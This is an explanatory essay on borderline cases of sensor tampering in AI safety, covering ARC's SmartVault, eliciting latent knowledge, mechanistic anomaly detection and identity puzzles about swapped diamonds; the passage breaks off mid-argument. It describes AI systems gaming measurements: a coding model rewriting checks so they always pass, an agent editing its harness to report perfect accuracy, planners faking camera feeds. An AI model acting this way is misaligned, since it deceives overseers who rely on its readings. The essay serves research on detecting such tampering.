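# Borderline cases in defining sensor tampering: swapped objects, repaired cameras and approved sensor changes

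## What is sensor tampering, and what is the normal reason for a sensor reading?

Sensor tampering means making cameras, gauges or other measuring devices report a good outcome whether or not the outcome is good. In AI safety, the term covers cases where people train or select an AI system by its readings, and the system gets good readings by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. Some papers call this "measurement tampering". It can arise wherever people cannot check an outcome directly and must rely on indicators of it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, 2023) gives the everyday example of a model that writes code and earns a reward when the code passes automatic checks. Such a model may leave the code broken and rewrite the checks so that they always pass.

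That example is easy to judge, but an AI that repairs a dead camera, or replaces a sensor with its owner's agreement, is a harder case. Both acts interfere with the measurement and lead to better readings. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions, has proposed distinguishing such cases by whether a good reading occurs for the normal reason, meaning the reason that held in situations where people know there was no tampering. If it does, the reading is trustworthy.

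### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the standard example, an imaginary building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond against theft. It has many sensors and actuators (moving parts under computer control). The actuators combine in ways too complicated for the owner to operate by hand, so the owner has an AI operate them.

The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a plan (a proposed sequence of actions) and forecasts what the sensors will show if the vault carries out that plan. People rate how good the result looks in the forecast footage. Another model learns to predict those ratings, so the system can score plans that no person has looked at. The system then searches many plans, and the vault carries out the one with the best score.

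People don't have to understand a plan in this arrangement, only judge its result. This is the design's attraction, because a person can follow a short plan, such as shutting a door when somebody approaches, but useful plans may be far too intricate for that. The weakness is that people judge the result from a picture. A plan that keeps the thief out and a plan that lets him leave with the diamond while the camera goes on showing it will get the same rating, which gives the search no basis for preferring the first. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that if faking the picture is easier, the search may well end up with a plan that does so. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive, because the search selects plans using a score that depends on the picture.

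More cameras would help for a while. Christiano's team recommends having many independent sensors but does not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and adding sensors year after year to protect the diamond from one's own security system seems like a bad position to be in. Sending a person to look does not solve the problem in the worst case, because the person's report is another sensor reading, and the system might overpower the person and write the report itself.

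A better place to look is inside the predictor. If a plan will hack the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts the picture that the hacked camera will show, its internal calculation almost certainly accounts for the hack. The model then already contains the information that people lack, and the problem of getting it out is called "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The obvious method is to train the model to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" in situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues explain why this may fail. A model might learn to report what is in the room, or it might learn to report what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in simple situations, so training gives no reason to expect the first.

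### The normal reason

ARC's later proposal examines the cause of the reading instead of using the questions. It starts with a clean training set, which contains situations where people are confident that no tampering occurred. They might be confident because a weak AI was operating the vault and its plans were simple enough for people to follow completely. Roger and colleagues call this a trusted set, and suggest that it could also come from an AI that has only learned to imitate human demonstrations and has not yet been trained for high reward.

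On the clean training set, good readings and good outcomes go together. Elsewhere, the readings can be good when the outcome is bad. In the Redwood paper, a case where all the sensors report success is called a real positive if the success is real and a fake positive if it is not. The paper's example is a miniature vault written in a few lines of Python. Its three measurements are how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber's code removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and other code has already rewritten the functions that report shine and description. All three measurements are therefore the same as they would be with the diamond in place.

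To explain what counts as a reason for a sensor reading, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from how peculiar the pattern "the diamond appears to stay in the vault" is. An image of a diamond is a particular arrangement of millions of pixels, and it has to be consistent across several camera angles and from one moment to the next. If a predictor keeps producing this pattern, its behavior needs an explanation.

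The normal reason is the explanation of why readings look good on the clean training set. ARC wants a mechanical explanation, which treats the finished model as a large set of numbers and describes how those numbers, applied to these inputs, produce the good readings. It ignores the predictor's history, in which training fitted the model to a reality where diamonds stay where they are. The explanation will differ from one predictor to another. A crude predictor might treat "diamond" as a basic object whose properties persist. A more detailed one might simulate physics, and the explanation would then involve light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

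A tampering criterion is a rule that sorts good-looking readings into acceptable and suspect. ARC's rule accepts a reading if the normal reason explains it and treats it as suspect if something else does. Researchers call the general technique mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that the model produced by an unusual internal mechanism, even if they look ordinary.

Finding such an explanation inside a real network, and checking whether it covers a new case, is still an unsolved problem. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, says that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is mostly a low priority. ARC has not dropped the idea, though. *returning to arc*, a post announcing a return to ARC as executive director, still describes explanations as likely to help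 define an AI's goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, but says that ARC has done little on this recently.

This criterion may be too strict and flag harmless acts, or too lax and pass harmful ones, depending on how finely one describes the normal reason. For example, "a diamond is there" and "these atoms were never disturbed" are different tests, even though both are true of the vault on every day without tampering.

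### From the diamond to the screen

Light reflects off the diamond into the camera, where photodetectors turn it into a signal. A computer stores the signal as a recording, and a screen shows the recording to the person who does the rating. A plan can interfere at any point in this chain, and the picture on the screen can still look good.

Christiano and colleagues go through a chain of this sort for the case they care about most, in which an AI looks after people and the people appear safe on camera. The data may not be coming from the camera, or the photodetectors may have failed. The camera may also work perfectly but point at a moving picture, at human-shaped automata, or at real people trained to act happy. Christiano and colleagues add that after a break like this, the picture looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it so. For example, a moving picture in front of the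 lens could show anything, and it shows a contented household because somebody chose that.

The chain of causes behind a sensor reading also extends through time. When the screen shows the same diamond at 7:05 and at 7:06, part of the normal explanation is that the diamond stayed there from one minute to the next, and a thief can interfere with that without touching any equipment. The end of the chain is also less definite than it looks. The Alignment Research Center considers the possibility that a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre. On that definition, whoever takes over the data centre controls the reading, even if the camera is intact.

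Six cases will test the criterion, each changing the chain in a different way. The two swaps, the novel defence and the basic idea of a camera that no longer shows the room come from ARC's writing. The other two cases are ordinary maintenance, set in the vault.

- In the *faked feed*, a thief takes the diamond while the AI's plan sends the recorder an old picture of it in place of the live signal. The altered link is the one between camera and recording.
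- In the *swap for a fake*, a thief removes the diamond between two frames of video and sets down an imitation that he has made to reflect light in the same way. The altered link is the object, while light, camera, recording and screen work as they always did.
- In the *swap for an identical diamond*, the replacement matches the original down to the position of each atom. The altered link is again the object, but only in its history, since nothing about its present state is different.
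- In the *repaired camera*, the camera breaks down while the diamond sits untouched, and the AI mends it so that the picture comes back. The altered link is the camera.
- In the *approved upgrade*, the AI changes a working sensor with its owner's permission, perhaps by fitting a sharper camera or new recording software. The altered link is the camera or the recording, depending on the upgrade.
- In the *novel defence*, a thief comes for the diamond and the AI stops him by a method that never occurred in the clean training set. Every link from the diamond to the screen stays as it was, and the change lies further back, in why the diamond is still there to be filmed.

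Christiano and colleagues mostly leave borderline cases aside because they think an AI that gets the clear cases right may be safe enough. But a planner's search will include borderline plans, and the criterion will have to classify each one as tampering or not.

### What a planner does with a criterion

In the SmartVault, the system applies the criterion to the plans its search finds, before the actuators carry them out. The Alignment Research Center proposes that the system pick plans for which the diamond appears safe, unless it plausibly appears safe for abnormal reasons. The planner may choose any plan that passes and is steered away from flagged plans.

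This makes a small gap in the definition much more serious than it would be in a dictionary. The Alignment Research Center illustrates the danger with an old test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, one picks a smaller number *a* and divides *aⁿ* by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes, but so do some numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, whichever *a* one picks. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by a kind of coincidence, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

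Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat primality test without being prime, but they are so rare that someone who tests numbers at random could reasonably treat the test as a definition of "prime". If a computer searches for a large number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, it may well return a Carmichael number, because those are the easiest numbers to find that meet both requirements. In the same way, a criterion that is right about nearly every plan people have looked at can fail once a planner searches for plans that satisfy it.

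The harm from an overly strict criterion is harder to notice. If the criterion flags every change to a camera, the planner won't repair broken cameras. Ruling out one plan hardly matters when there are a hundred other ways to protect the diamond, but the thief will get the diamond if the flagged plan was the only one that would have stopped the theft.

A similar choice already arises in software. Some AI agents now improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the program that runs the agent's language model, scores its results and selects which version to keep. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a two-line edit that replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. To test whether other models could detect such edits, they inserted them into records of real self-improvement runs.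 They matched each one with a benign edit at the same place and with the same apparent purpose, so that an edit's location would not reveal whether it was tampering.

The auditing models both missed tampering and flagged benign edits. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the benign edits, but it found just 24.8% of the tampering. A small Qwen model that the team had trained for the job found 83.4% of the tampering but also flagged 81.2% of the benign edits. Claude Opus 5 found 84.2% and wrongly flagged 9.4%. If Opus 5 filtered edits like the planted ones in a loop of this kind, it would still reject about one benign edit in eleven and let through about one tampering edit in six. Because the loop keeps whichever version scores best, a tampering edit that got through with an accuracy of 1.0 would probably be kept.

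## How is the normal reason found, and how much detail does it contain?

Paul Christiano turned the idea of a normal reason into a procedure in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection. The procedure is to search for an explanation of why the predictor keeps forecasting a safe-looking diamond on the clean training set, then check whether that explanation also covers the forecast for a new plan.

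An algorithm would find the explanation, so nobody has to look inside the predictor and recognise a diamond. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation could be as large as the network it explains and just as incomprehensible to people. People supply the clean training set and an estimate of how clean it is. The level of detail therefore depends on what the search finds and on the rule for deciding whether an explanation covers a new case, and nobody chooses it directly.

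### Mechanistic and teleological explanations

ARC wants an explanation that starts from the predictor's weights, the numbers set by training. Christiano calls this explanation mechanistic. He contrasts it with the teleological (purpose-based) explanation that the predictor forecasts a diamond because training fitted it to reality. He thinks a mechanistic explanation should exist because the weights alone determine what the predictor does, so the explanation doesn't need the training history.

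The teleological explanation cannot serve as a tampering criterion because it is equally true of the faked feed. Training fitted the predictor to reality, and in reality a hacked recorder that receives an old picture shows that picture, so the predictor forecasts it correctly. The same explanation covers every correct forecast, so a criterion based on it would class every successful act of tampering as normal. A mechanistic explanation can distinguish the cases, because the predictor has to calculate the faked feed from the old picture and not from light coming from the diamond.

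Christiano wants a "heuristic argument" rather than a proof. If the predictor simulates physics in detail, nobody could prove from its weights that a diamond present at one moment will probably be present at the next. A heuristic argument makes reasonable default assumptions (for instance, that two quantities are unrelated unless there is some reason to connect them) and can be overturned if somebody points out a fact that it missed. It must show which of the predictor's internal quantities are correlated and why that leads to sensible forecasts, rather than just assert that the predictor works.

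In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar objected that such an explanation may stop matching what people care about. The predictor's apparent notion of a lasting object might really be a group of circuits that behave that way only in situations like those in the clean training set. On a new input, the same circuits might produce the same picture after the diamond has gone, and the explanation would still apply. Christiano answered that the procedure tries every part of the explanation that is sufficient for the clean training set, so only one of these parts needs to fail to cover the new case. He also asked for a concrete example of what would be happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and what circuit would handle both that and the ordinary case. He could not construct one and tentatively believed that none exists, but he conceded that nobody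 can settle this without a definition of "explanation".

Kumar also suspected that the proposal is true by definition. If "the predictor knows the diamond is gone" just means that the usual explanation of its forecast fails, no counterexample is possible. Christiano replied that one can drop the word "knows" and look for a more definite counterexample, in which ordinary training produces a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the sensors, but no heuristic argument separates that plan from the normal reason. This seems a fair answer, though the test can't be run until there are heuristic arguments to use in it.

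### The rule for flagging a plan

The appendix of the Alignment Research Center's post gives a rule for the simplest situation, in which the diamond can look safe for N different reasons but only one applies in any given case. Reason k has probability *p*ₖ on the clean training set. Its share *s*ₖ of the good-looking cases is *p*ₖ divided by the sum of all N probabilities.

Some of these reasons may be bad, such as sensor tampering. Tampering can be among them even if nobody tampered with anything, because it may still have had a small probability in those situations, and the best explanation of the forecasts will then include it. People can't tell which of the N reasons are bad, but if they prepared the clean training set carefully, they can be confident that the bad reasons together have a share of at most some small number ε.

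Christiano calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε. Any such set might be the complete list of good reasons. The rule flags a new input if any plausibly good set fails to explain it.

Suppose reason k alone is responsible for an input. The sets of reasons that fail to explain this input are those without k. The largest of them contains all the other reasons and has a total share of 1 − *s*ₖ. A set counts as plausibly good when its total share is at least 1 − ε, and the rule flags the input when some plausibly good set fails to explain it. This happens exactly when *s*ₖ ≤ ε.

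If ε is an upper limit on the bad reasons, each of them has a share of ε or less, and the rule flags them all. It also flags every harmless reason that is equally rare, including any that never occurred on the clean training set and so has a share of zero, which is how false alarms on novel defences arise. Fewer than 1/ε reasons can pass, because the shares add up to 1.

The following example, with made-up figures that do not come from ARC, shows the rule at work with ε = 0.0002.

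| Why the diamond looks safe | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbed the diamond | 0.90 | passes |
| The vault stopped a theft | 0.06 | passes |
| A technician serviced the camera | 0.03 | passes |
| The owner cleaned the diamond and put it back | 0.0099 | passes |
| Somebody tampered with the sensors | 0.0001 | flagged |

The reasons other than tampering add up to 0.9999, which is more than the required 0.9998. They therefore form a plausibly good set that does not explain a case of tampering, so the rule correctly flags tampering. The reasons other than cleaning add up to only 0.9901, so every plausibly good set must include cleaning, and the rule correctly does not flag it.

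Now suppose the explanation splits servicing into 300 equally common kinds, such as a new lens, a new cable or a tightened screw. Each kind has a share of 0.0001, so the rule flags them all. Changing ε would not help. Each kind of servicing is exactly as common as tampering, so any ε large enough to flag tampering also flags all 300.

If the explanation instead combines servicing and tampering into one reason, "someone altered the camera", that reason has a share of 0.0301 and passes, so tampering passes too. Raising ε to 0.0301 would prevent this, but the rule would then also flag all servicing and cleaning.

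The events in the vault and their frequencies are the same in all three versions. The verdicts differ only because the explanation divides the reasons differently. Splitting reasons makes the criterion too strict, and merging them makes it too lax. If the explanation treated "nobody disturbed the diamond" as a separate reason for each of the 86,400 seconds in a day, each reason would have a share of about 0.00001, and the rule would flag even a diamond that nobody had touched.

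### What counts as one reason?

Christiano gave an extreme version of the problem with splitting. Let ε be one in a billion, and suppose that a billion equally important factors keep the diamond looking the same, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond looks safe because of type number 79,927,168. This type has a share of exactly ε, so the rule can't distinguish it from sensor tampering.

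He considered false alarms of this sort mild and manageable, and suggested two remedies. One is to make ε small enough by preparing a cleaner training set. The other is to have the AI propose a range of plans in which the various reasons occur about as often as they normally do. In the example with 300 kinds of servicing, a plausibly good set can leave out at most two kinds, so it still explains at least 99.98% of a batch of plans with the usual mixture of reasons. A batch with far more tampering than usual would stand out. This remedy helps less when the camera needs one particular rare repair, because then the AI can't propose plans with the usual mixture.

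The reasons in real networks do not come as a list, so Christiano replaced sets of reasons with sub-explanations. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignores the others. It is plausibly good if it still accounts for 1 − ε of the behavior on the clean training set. The rule is based on the smallest share of the new forecast that a plausibly good sub-explanation can account for.

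One way to ignore a mechanism is to hold some quantity at its usual value. Christiano described this for a model that decides whether to tell the truth or turn on its owners, and always decides to tell the truth on the training set. A sub-explanation that replaces the decision with a constant "tell the truth" explains the training behavior just as well, but it won't explain a lie. The same could work in the vault. Suppose the predictor computes whether the recorder is receiving an old picture, and the answer is always no on the clean training set. A sub-explanation that fixes the answer at "no" explains all the clean cases but not the faked feed.

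This depends heavily on which sub-explanations the rule allows. Christiano warned that choosing one must be like picking terms out of a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases good or bad at will. He worried that such a classifier could always supply a plausibly good reason that explains a given case. The opposite problem seems more pressing, because the rule looks for the sub-explanation that covers least. An unrestricted classifier could accept every case except the new input. The resulting sub-explanation would cover nearly all of the clean training set but leave that input unexplained, and since this could be done for any new input, the rule would flag them all.

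The limited number of terms in a sum prevents cherry-picking of single cases, but it does not determine what the terms should be. Christiano described a possible starting point in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. He considered a program that outputs 1 if either of two conditions, A or B, holds. In every example he knew with two clearly distinct mechanisms, a fast method could also tell them apart. Carmichael numbers are one such example, because a small change to the test for primes stops them from passing. He then asked whether, given an argument that treats A and B as separate cases, one can always find either a fast way to distinguish the two or a better argument that covers both and shows that they were never fundamentally separate.

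Allowing a better argument to unify two cases removes the most pointless splits. A single argument explains why an undisturbed diamond looks the same at every second of the day, so the 86,400 reasons become one. One argument may also cover the 300 kinds of servicing, since in each a technician restores a camera that then transmits light from the room as before.

But the answer to both halves of Christiano's question can be yes. A new lens and a new cable are separate entries in the service log, even though one argument covers both. An explanation can also still fail to separate the technician from the thief. "Someone altered the camera" is a poor explanation of a good picture, since most alterations would leave the screen blank. "Someone put the camera in a state where it shows a diamond" does explain the picture, but it covers both the technician and the thief. To distinguish them, the explanation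 has to include more of the route from the diamond to the screen.

### One reading at four levels of detail

Suppose the screen shows the diamond at 7:05 and again at 7:06, on an ordinary day without tampering. The following explanations of the picture at 7:06 are all true, and each adds something to the one before.

1. *A diamond is there.* The screen shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. How the picture gets from the vault to the screen does not matter.
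2. *The camera films a diamond that is there.* Light from a diamond in the vault enters the camera, the recorder stores the camera's signal, and the screen shows the recording.
3. *The camera films the same diamond.* In addition, the diamond in front of the camera at 7:06 is the one that was there at 7:05.
4. *These atoms were never disturbed.* In addition, the diamond is still there because nothing acted on it strongly enough to move it or change its structure.

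In the faked-feed and fake-diamond examples, the normal reason is false at every level of detail, because there is no diamond in the vault. In less clear-cut cases, it is true at some levels and false at others. If somebody plays an old recording while the diamond is safely in place, "a diamond is there" is true, but the camera is not filming it. If the owner takes the diamond out between 7:05 and 7:06, wipes it and puts it back, the camera films the same diamond, but somebody has disturbed it.

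Christiano moves between these levels. To show that the swap for a fake is abnormal, he describes the normal reason as light reflecting off an approximately stable arrangement of atoms. To argue that even a perfect replica would fail, he adds a fourth-level explanation, that the arrangement is stable because ordinary small disturbances are too weak to change it. He does not say that the criterion always has to reach that level.

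The level of detail determines which reasons count as separate under the ε rule. At the first level, all four harmless rows of the table have the same reason, "a diamond is there", with a share of 0.9999. At the fourth level, leaving the diamond alone and cleaning it are different reasons, and each needs a share above ε to pass. Cleaning passes only because the owner did it in about one in every hundred good-looking cases. If he had done it once in ten thousand, the rule would flag it. A fine level of detail therefore becomes too strict when the clean training set contains too few examples of the harmless things that can happen.

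The other links in the chain can also be described at different levels of detail. One can describe the camera as a working camera, as this particular camera, or as this camera in exactly the state the technician left it in. An explanation could include little detail about the diamond and a lot about the camera, or the reverse.

The available levels of detail also depend on the predictor, because the explanation describes the predictor's own calculations. If a crude predictor's weights contain nothing about forces acting on atoms, no explanation of its forecasts can reach the fourth level, whereas an explanation of a detailed physical simulation could. The same plan might therefore pass with one predictor and get flagged with a more accurate one.

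### What ARC has formalised since

In 2022 ARC divided its research about equally between defining heuristic arguments, using them to detect anomalies and working out how to find them. In 2025 it adopted a more measurable target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a good explanation of a network should let a computer estimate the network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs would, in the same computing time.

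An explanation might make it easier to estimate how likely a detector is to raise an alarm. Suppose the detector raises one only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of an alarm by running random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. If an explanation shows that the three conditions are independent, one can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

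Stated more exactly, the principle says that every type of network has an estimator, an algorithm that takes as input the network's weights and an explanation of how they work. For any choice of weights there has to be an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves, that makes the estimator competitive. If sampling would use 1/δ² inputs, the estimator may take about as long as sampling does, and its squared error may be at most δ² times the variance of the output. (ARC writes ε for δ, but this has nothing to do with the ε of the flagging rule.)

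An explanation could state the average output without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC uses the estimator to predict the answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network and measures its average error across them, so memorising a single number is not enough.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC admits it has not defined. Roughly, this means the estimator may not assume that unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has only those 100 results and the explanation contains no reason to expect the other inputs to be similar.

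An explanation should contain structure and leave out chance. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit has a hundred input bits but depends only on the first ten, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those bits. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, which the estimator has to find by trying combinations. This rule would exclude useless detail such as the random jitter of individual atoms. It doesn't settle which of the four levels in the vault example is right, because the diamond's presence, its identity and its being undisturbed are all part of the structure.

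The most concrete result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The team gave MLPs random weights and estimated their average output on random inputs without running any inputs through them. Their method starts with cumulants, which are statistics that describe the inputs. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method then estimates how each layer changes these statistics, until it reaches the output.

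Wu and colleagues beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions (the non-linear step in each unit), and the method handles depth less well than sampling does. Its advantage grows as the event becomes rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

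The method's form would suit Christiano's rule. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center says that many of its estimators produce their answer by combining terms that there is no reason to think are correlated. A sub-explanation could then keep some terms and drop others, which is the kind of choice Christiano asked for. He had already cited the propagation of cumulants as a guide to that choice in 2022.

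But a network with random weights has learned nothing about diamonds or cameras and contains no regularity to explain. ARC notes that in this setting the explanation might as well be empty. The result shows that one can estimate a network's behavior without sampling, but not that anyone can find an explanation of something a network has learned.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends related methods to other random problems, such as estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. ARC also runs a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimators for random networks. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on a trained network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final set of weights. An outside assessment, *ARC's research agenda*, describes the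 work on random MLPs as the one concrete result.

Explanations of trained networks are at a much earlier stage. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s overview describes a plan to watch a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, because a finished network could in principle be too scrambled for anyone to recover its structure. To decide what counts as structure, ARC is looking at sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that captures everything regular about an object, so that the remaining details look random. The overview calls these ideas half-baked and says ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

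People also disagree about how much an explanation may leave out. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant asked how an explanation could reliably include a model's secret scheming, which doesn't affect its performance in training, without also including countless other things that don't affect it. The same question arises for a tampering mechanism that never operates on the clean training set. Another participant, who had since returned to ARC, replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier.

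Outside ARC, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that an explanation of a neural network concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, follow causes step by step and be open to refutation. They also argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined quantity. That would help reject false explanations, but the four explanations of the reading at 7:06 are all true.

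Complete success with the matching sampling principle would still not be enough to produce a tampering criterion. The principle limits an estimator's average error over randomly chosen questions, and ARC says it does not expect this limit to hold for questions an adversary chooses. A planner that searches for plans that pass the tampering check is much closer to an adversary than to a random choice.

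Christiano thinks that finding explanations at all is the bottleneck. In *returning to arc* he writes that good explanations very likely exist for everything a computer does, including the behavior of large neural networks, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

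## Is it tampering to swap the diamond for an identical one?

A video camera takes still frames a few hundredths of a second apart and records nothing between them. In the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Paul Christiano imagines a thief who takes the diamond after one frame and puts down a fake before the next. No frame shows an arm or an empty pedestal, and the picture on the screen doesn't change.

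Christiano argues that after the swap, the picture stays the same for a completely different reason. On an ordinary day, the diamond's atoms stay roughly where they are, so the light reflecting off them looks the same from one frame to the next. In the heist, the thief took those atoms away, and the picture stayed the same because he had noted what the diamond looked like and made something that reflects light in the same way. If he had made a worse copy, the picture would have changed.

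Few people would object to flagging this swap for a fake, because the owner ends up without a diamond. Christiano then makes the stronger claim that the normal reason would fail even if the replacement were a perfect, atom-for-atom replica.

### What the replica argument proves

The argument depends on why a diamond keeps its shape. Each atom sits in a potential well, a position that it takes energy to leave, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. Heat, light and vibration disturb the atoms all the time, but too weakly to push them out of their wells, so the arrangement lasts. That explanation is false for the swap, which disturbed every atom in the stone much more strongly. The arrangement is the same afterwards only because somebody engineered the disturbance to leave it unchanged.

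This account of causes is hard to fault, but it shows only that the stone now in the vault has a different history from the original. It doesn't show that the owner has lost anything of value, since the replica weighs the same, would get the same grade from a jeweller and would cut glass just as well.

The thief's motive is also puzzling. A thief who can make a perfect replica already has one such diamond before he enters the vault, and he still has only one when he leaves. He gains from the swap only if he or his buyer cares which stone is the original. An AI planner could make the same swap without caring about that, because the copy looks the same on camera.

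Christiano suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, one can define whatever the robber did as "not stealing the diamond". He doesn't say that every abnormal reason amounts to theft. The planner doesn't depend on that stronger claim, because it only has to avoid plans that look suspicious. It can therefore flag the replica as a precaution, whether or not the flag is a false alarm.

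Philosophers have looked for the same kind of causal link in asking what makes a later object the same one as an earlier object. In *Sticking Stages Together*, Hawley argues that an object's later state depends causally on its own earlier state in a way that it doesn't depend on the states of other objects. This relation is called immanent causation. She points out that similarity is not enough, because if she dips a green tennis ball in purple paint, tomorrow's purple ball is the same ball, even though many other balls look more like the original green one. An unbroken path through space and time isn't enough either, since one can trace a continuous path through a cauldron of porridge without following any single blob.

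The potential wells are a physical example of immanent causation. But the replica's state also depends on the original's state. If the diamond had had a scratch, the thief would have copied it. This dependence runs through his measurements and tools instead of through the stone, and he could have chosen to leave the scratch out. If a banana vanished and an identical one appeared somewhere else, with the causal relation intact but the path broken, our usual guides to identity would conflict. Hawley says there would be no clear answer about whether it was the same banana.

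The Alignment Research Center set one of its proposed practice problems in the Game of Life, which has no physical matter, only a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. One sensor monitors the cell at position (25, 25) and another the cell at (75, 75). In the training cases, the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, because one glider has travelled the 50 cells between them. In the test case, two separate gliders reach the two sensors, also 200 steps apart.

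In the test case, both sensors work correctly and each has a live cell in front of it. A glider carries no material as it moves, because the cells stay in place and only switch on and off. "The same glider" can therefore only mean that the earlier pattern produced the later one. A criterion that separates one glider from two distinguishes them by their causes, but it doesn't establish whether that difference should matter to anyone.

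### Three owners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) distinguishes two senses of "identical". Things are qualitatively identical if they exactly resemble each other, and numerically identical if they are really one thing. A diamond that somebody has just cleaned is numerically the same diamond but qualitatively different. The replica is qualitatively identical to the original diamond but numerically different, because it is another stone.

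A camera can only record how things look. The Alignment Research Center notes that the diamond's steady position and appearance suggest that it is "the same diamond", but the viewer infers this from the footage. How much this inference matters depends on the owner.

Suppose three owners have identical vaults. The first inherited her diamond from her grandmother and wants that stone. The second holds diamonds as an investment and wants any stone of the same grade. The third has told the AI to exchange his diamond for another of the same quality, perhaps because he has sold the old one. The same swap then takes place in all three vaults. For the heir, it is theft. The investor may dislike that a stranger entered his vault, but he has lost nothing he wanted to keep. In the third vault, the AI has followed the owner's instruction.

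| Owner | What the swap amounts to | Normal reason: "the camera films a diamond that is there" | Normal reason: "the camera films the same diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heir | theft | passes it, too lax | flags it, correctly |
| Investor | no loss | passes it, correctly | flags it, too strict |
| Owner who ordered the exchange | obedience | passes it, correctly | flags it, too strict |

An explanation that requires the atoms never to have been disturbed gives the same verdicts on the swap as "the same diamond".

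The cases of the heir and the investor together pose a problem for any criterion that an algorithm derives from past data. If nobody has ever swapped a diamond in either vault, the two clean training sets can be exactly alike, and so can the two predictors. Any procedure that finds the normal reason from the training set and the predictor will then classify the swap the same way for both owners, and it will be wrong for one of them. The footage doesn't show the heir's attachment to her grandmother's stone, so somebody has to specify separately what the owner values, for example by choosing which sensors to install or by telling the system directly. Roger and colleagues do this in their miniature vault by stipulating that any diamond object counts as success.

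The investor could show that he doesn't mind exchanges by having his stones exchanged occasionally while the clean training set is being collected. If exchanges then made up more than the share ε of good-looking cases, the rule from the Alignment Research Center's post would pass them. But it would pass them because they occur often enough in the training set, not because he doesn't mind them. If only his dealer made the exchanges during training, the rule might still flag the same exchange by anyone else.

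For the third owner, the criterion can also fail in the opposite direction. If the AI ignores his instruction, the old diamond stays on its pedestal and appears on screen for the normal reason, at every level of detail, even though the AI hasn't done its job. Testing why the reading looks good can't reveal this, because in this vault the reading would look just as good if the AI had done what he asked.

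Some philosophers would say that the three owners are asking different questions. Peter Geach defended a view called relative identity, which holds that it makes no sense to ask whether *a* is the same as *b* until one says "the same what?" The replica could be the same grade of diamond without being the same heirloom. This view is controversial as a theory of identity, but asking "the same what?" is useful when writing a specification. "Keep the diamond safe" leaves open whether the owner wants to keep the same heirloom or just a diamond of the same grade.

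### One atom at a time

Even if the heir asks for the finest possible description, in which the normal reason mentions individual atoms, it is hard to say when a gradual replacement becomes theft. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms. Suppose the thief replaces them one by one with other carbon atoms, putting each new atom exactly where the old one was. At the end, the vault contains a stone with none of its original atoms, just as it would after a sudden swap.

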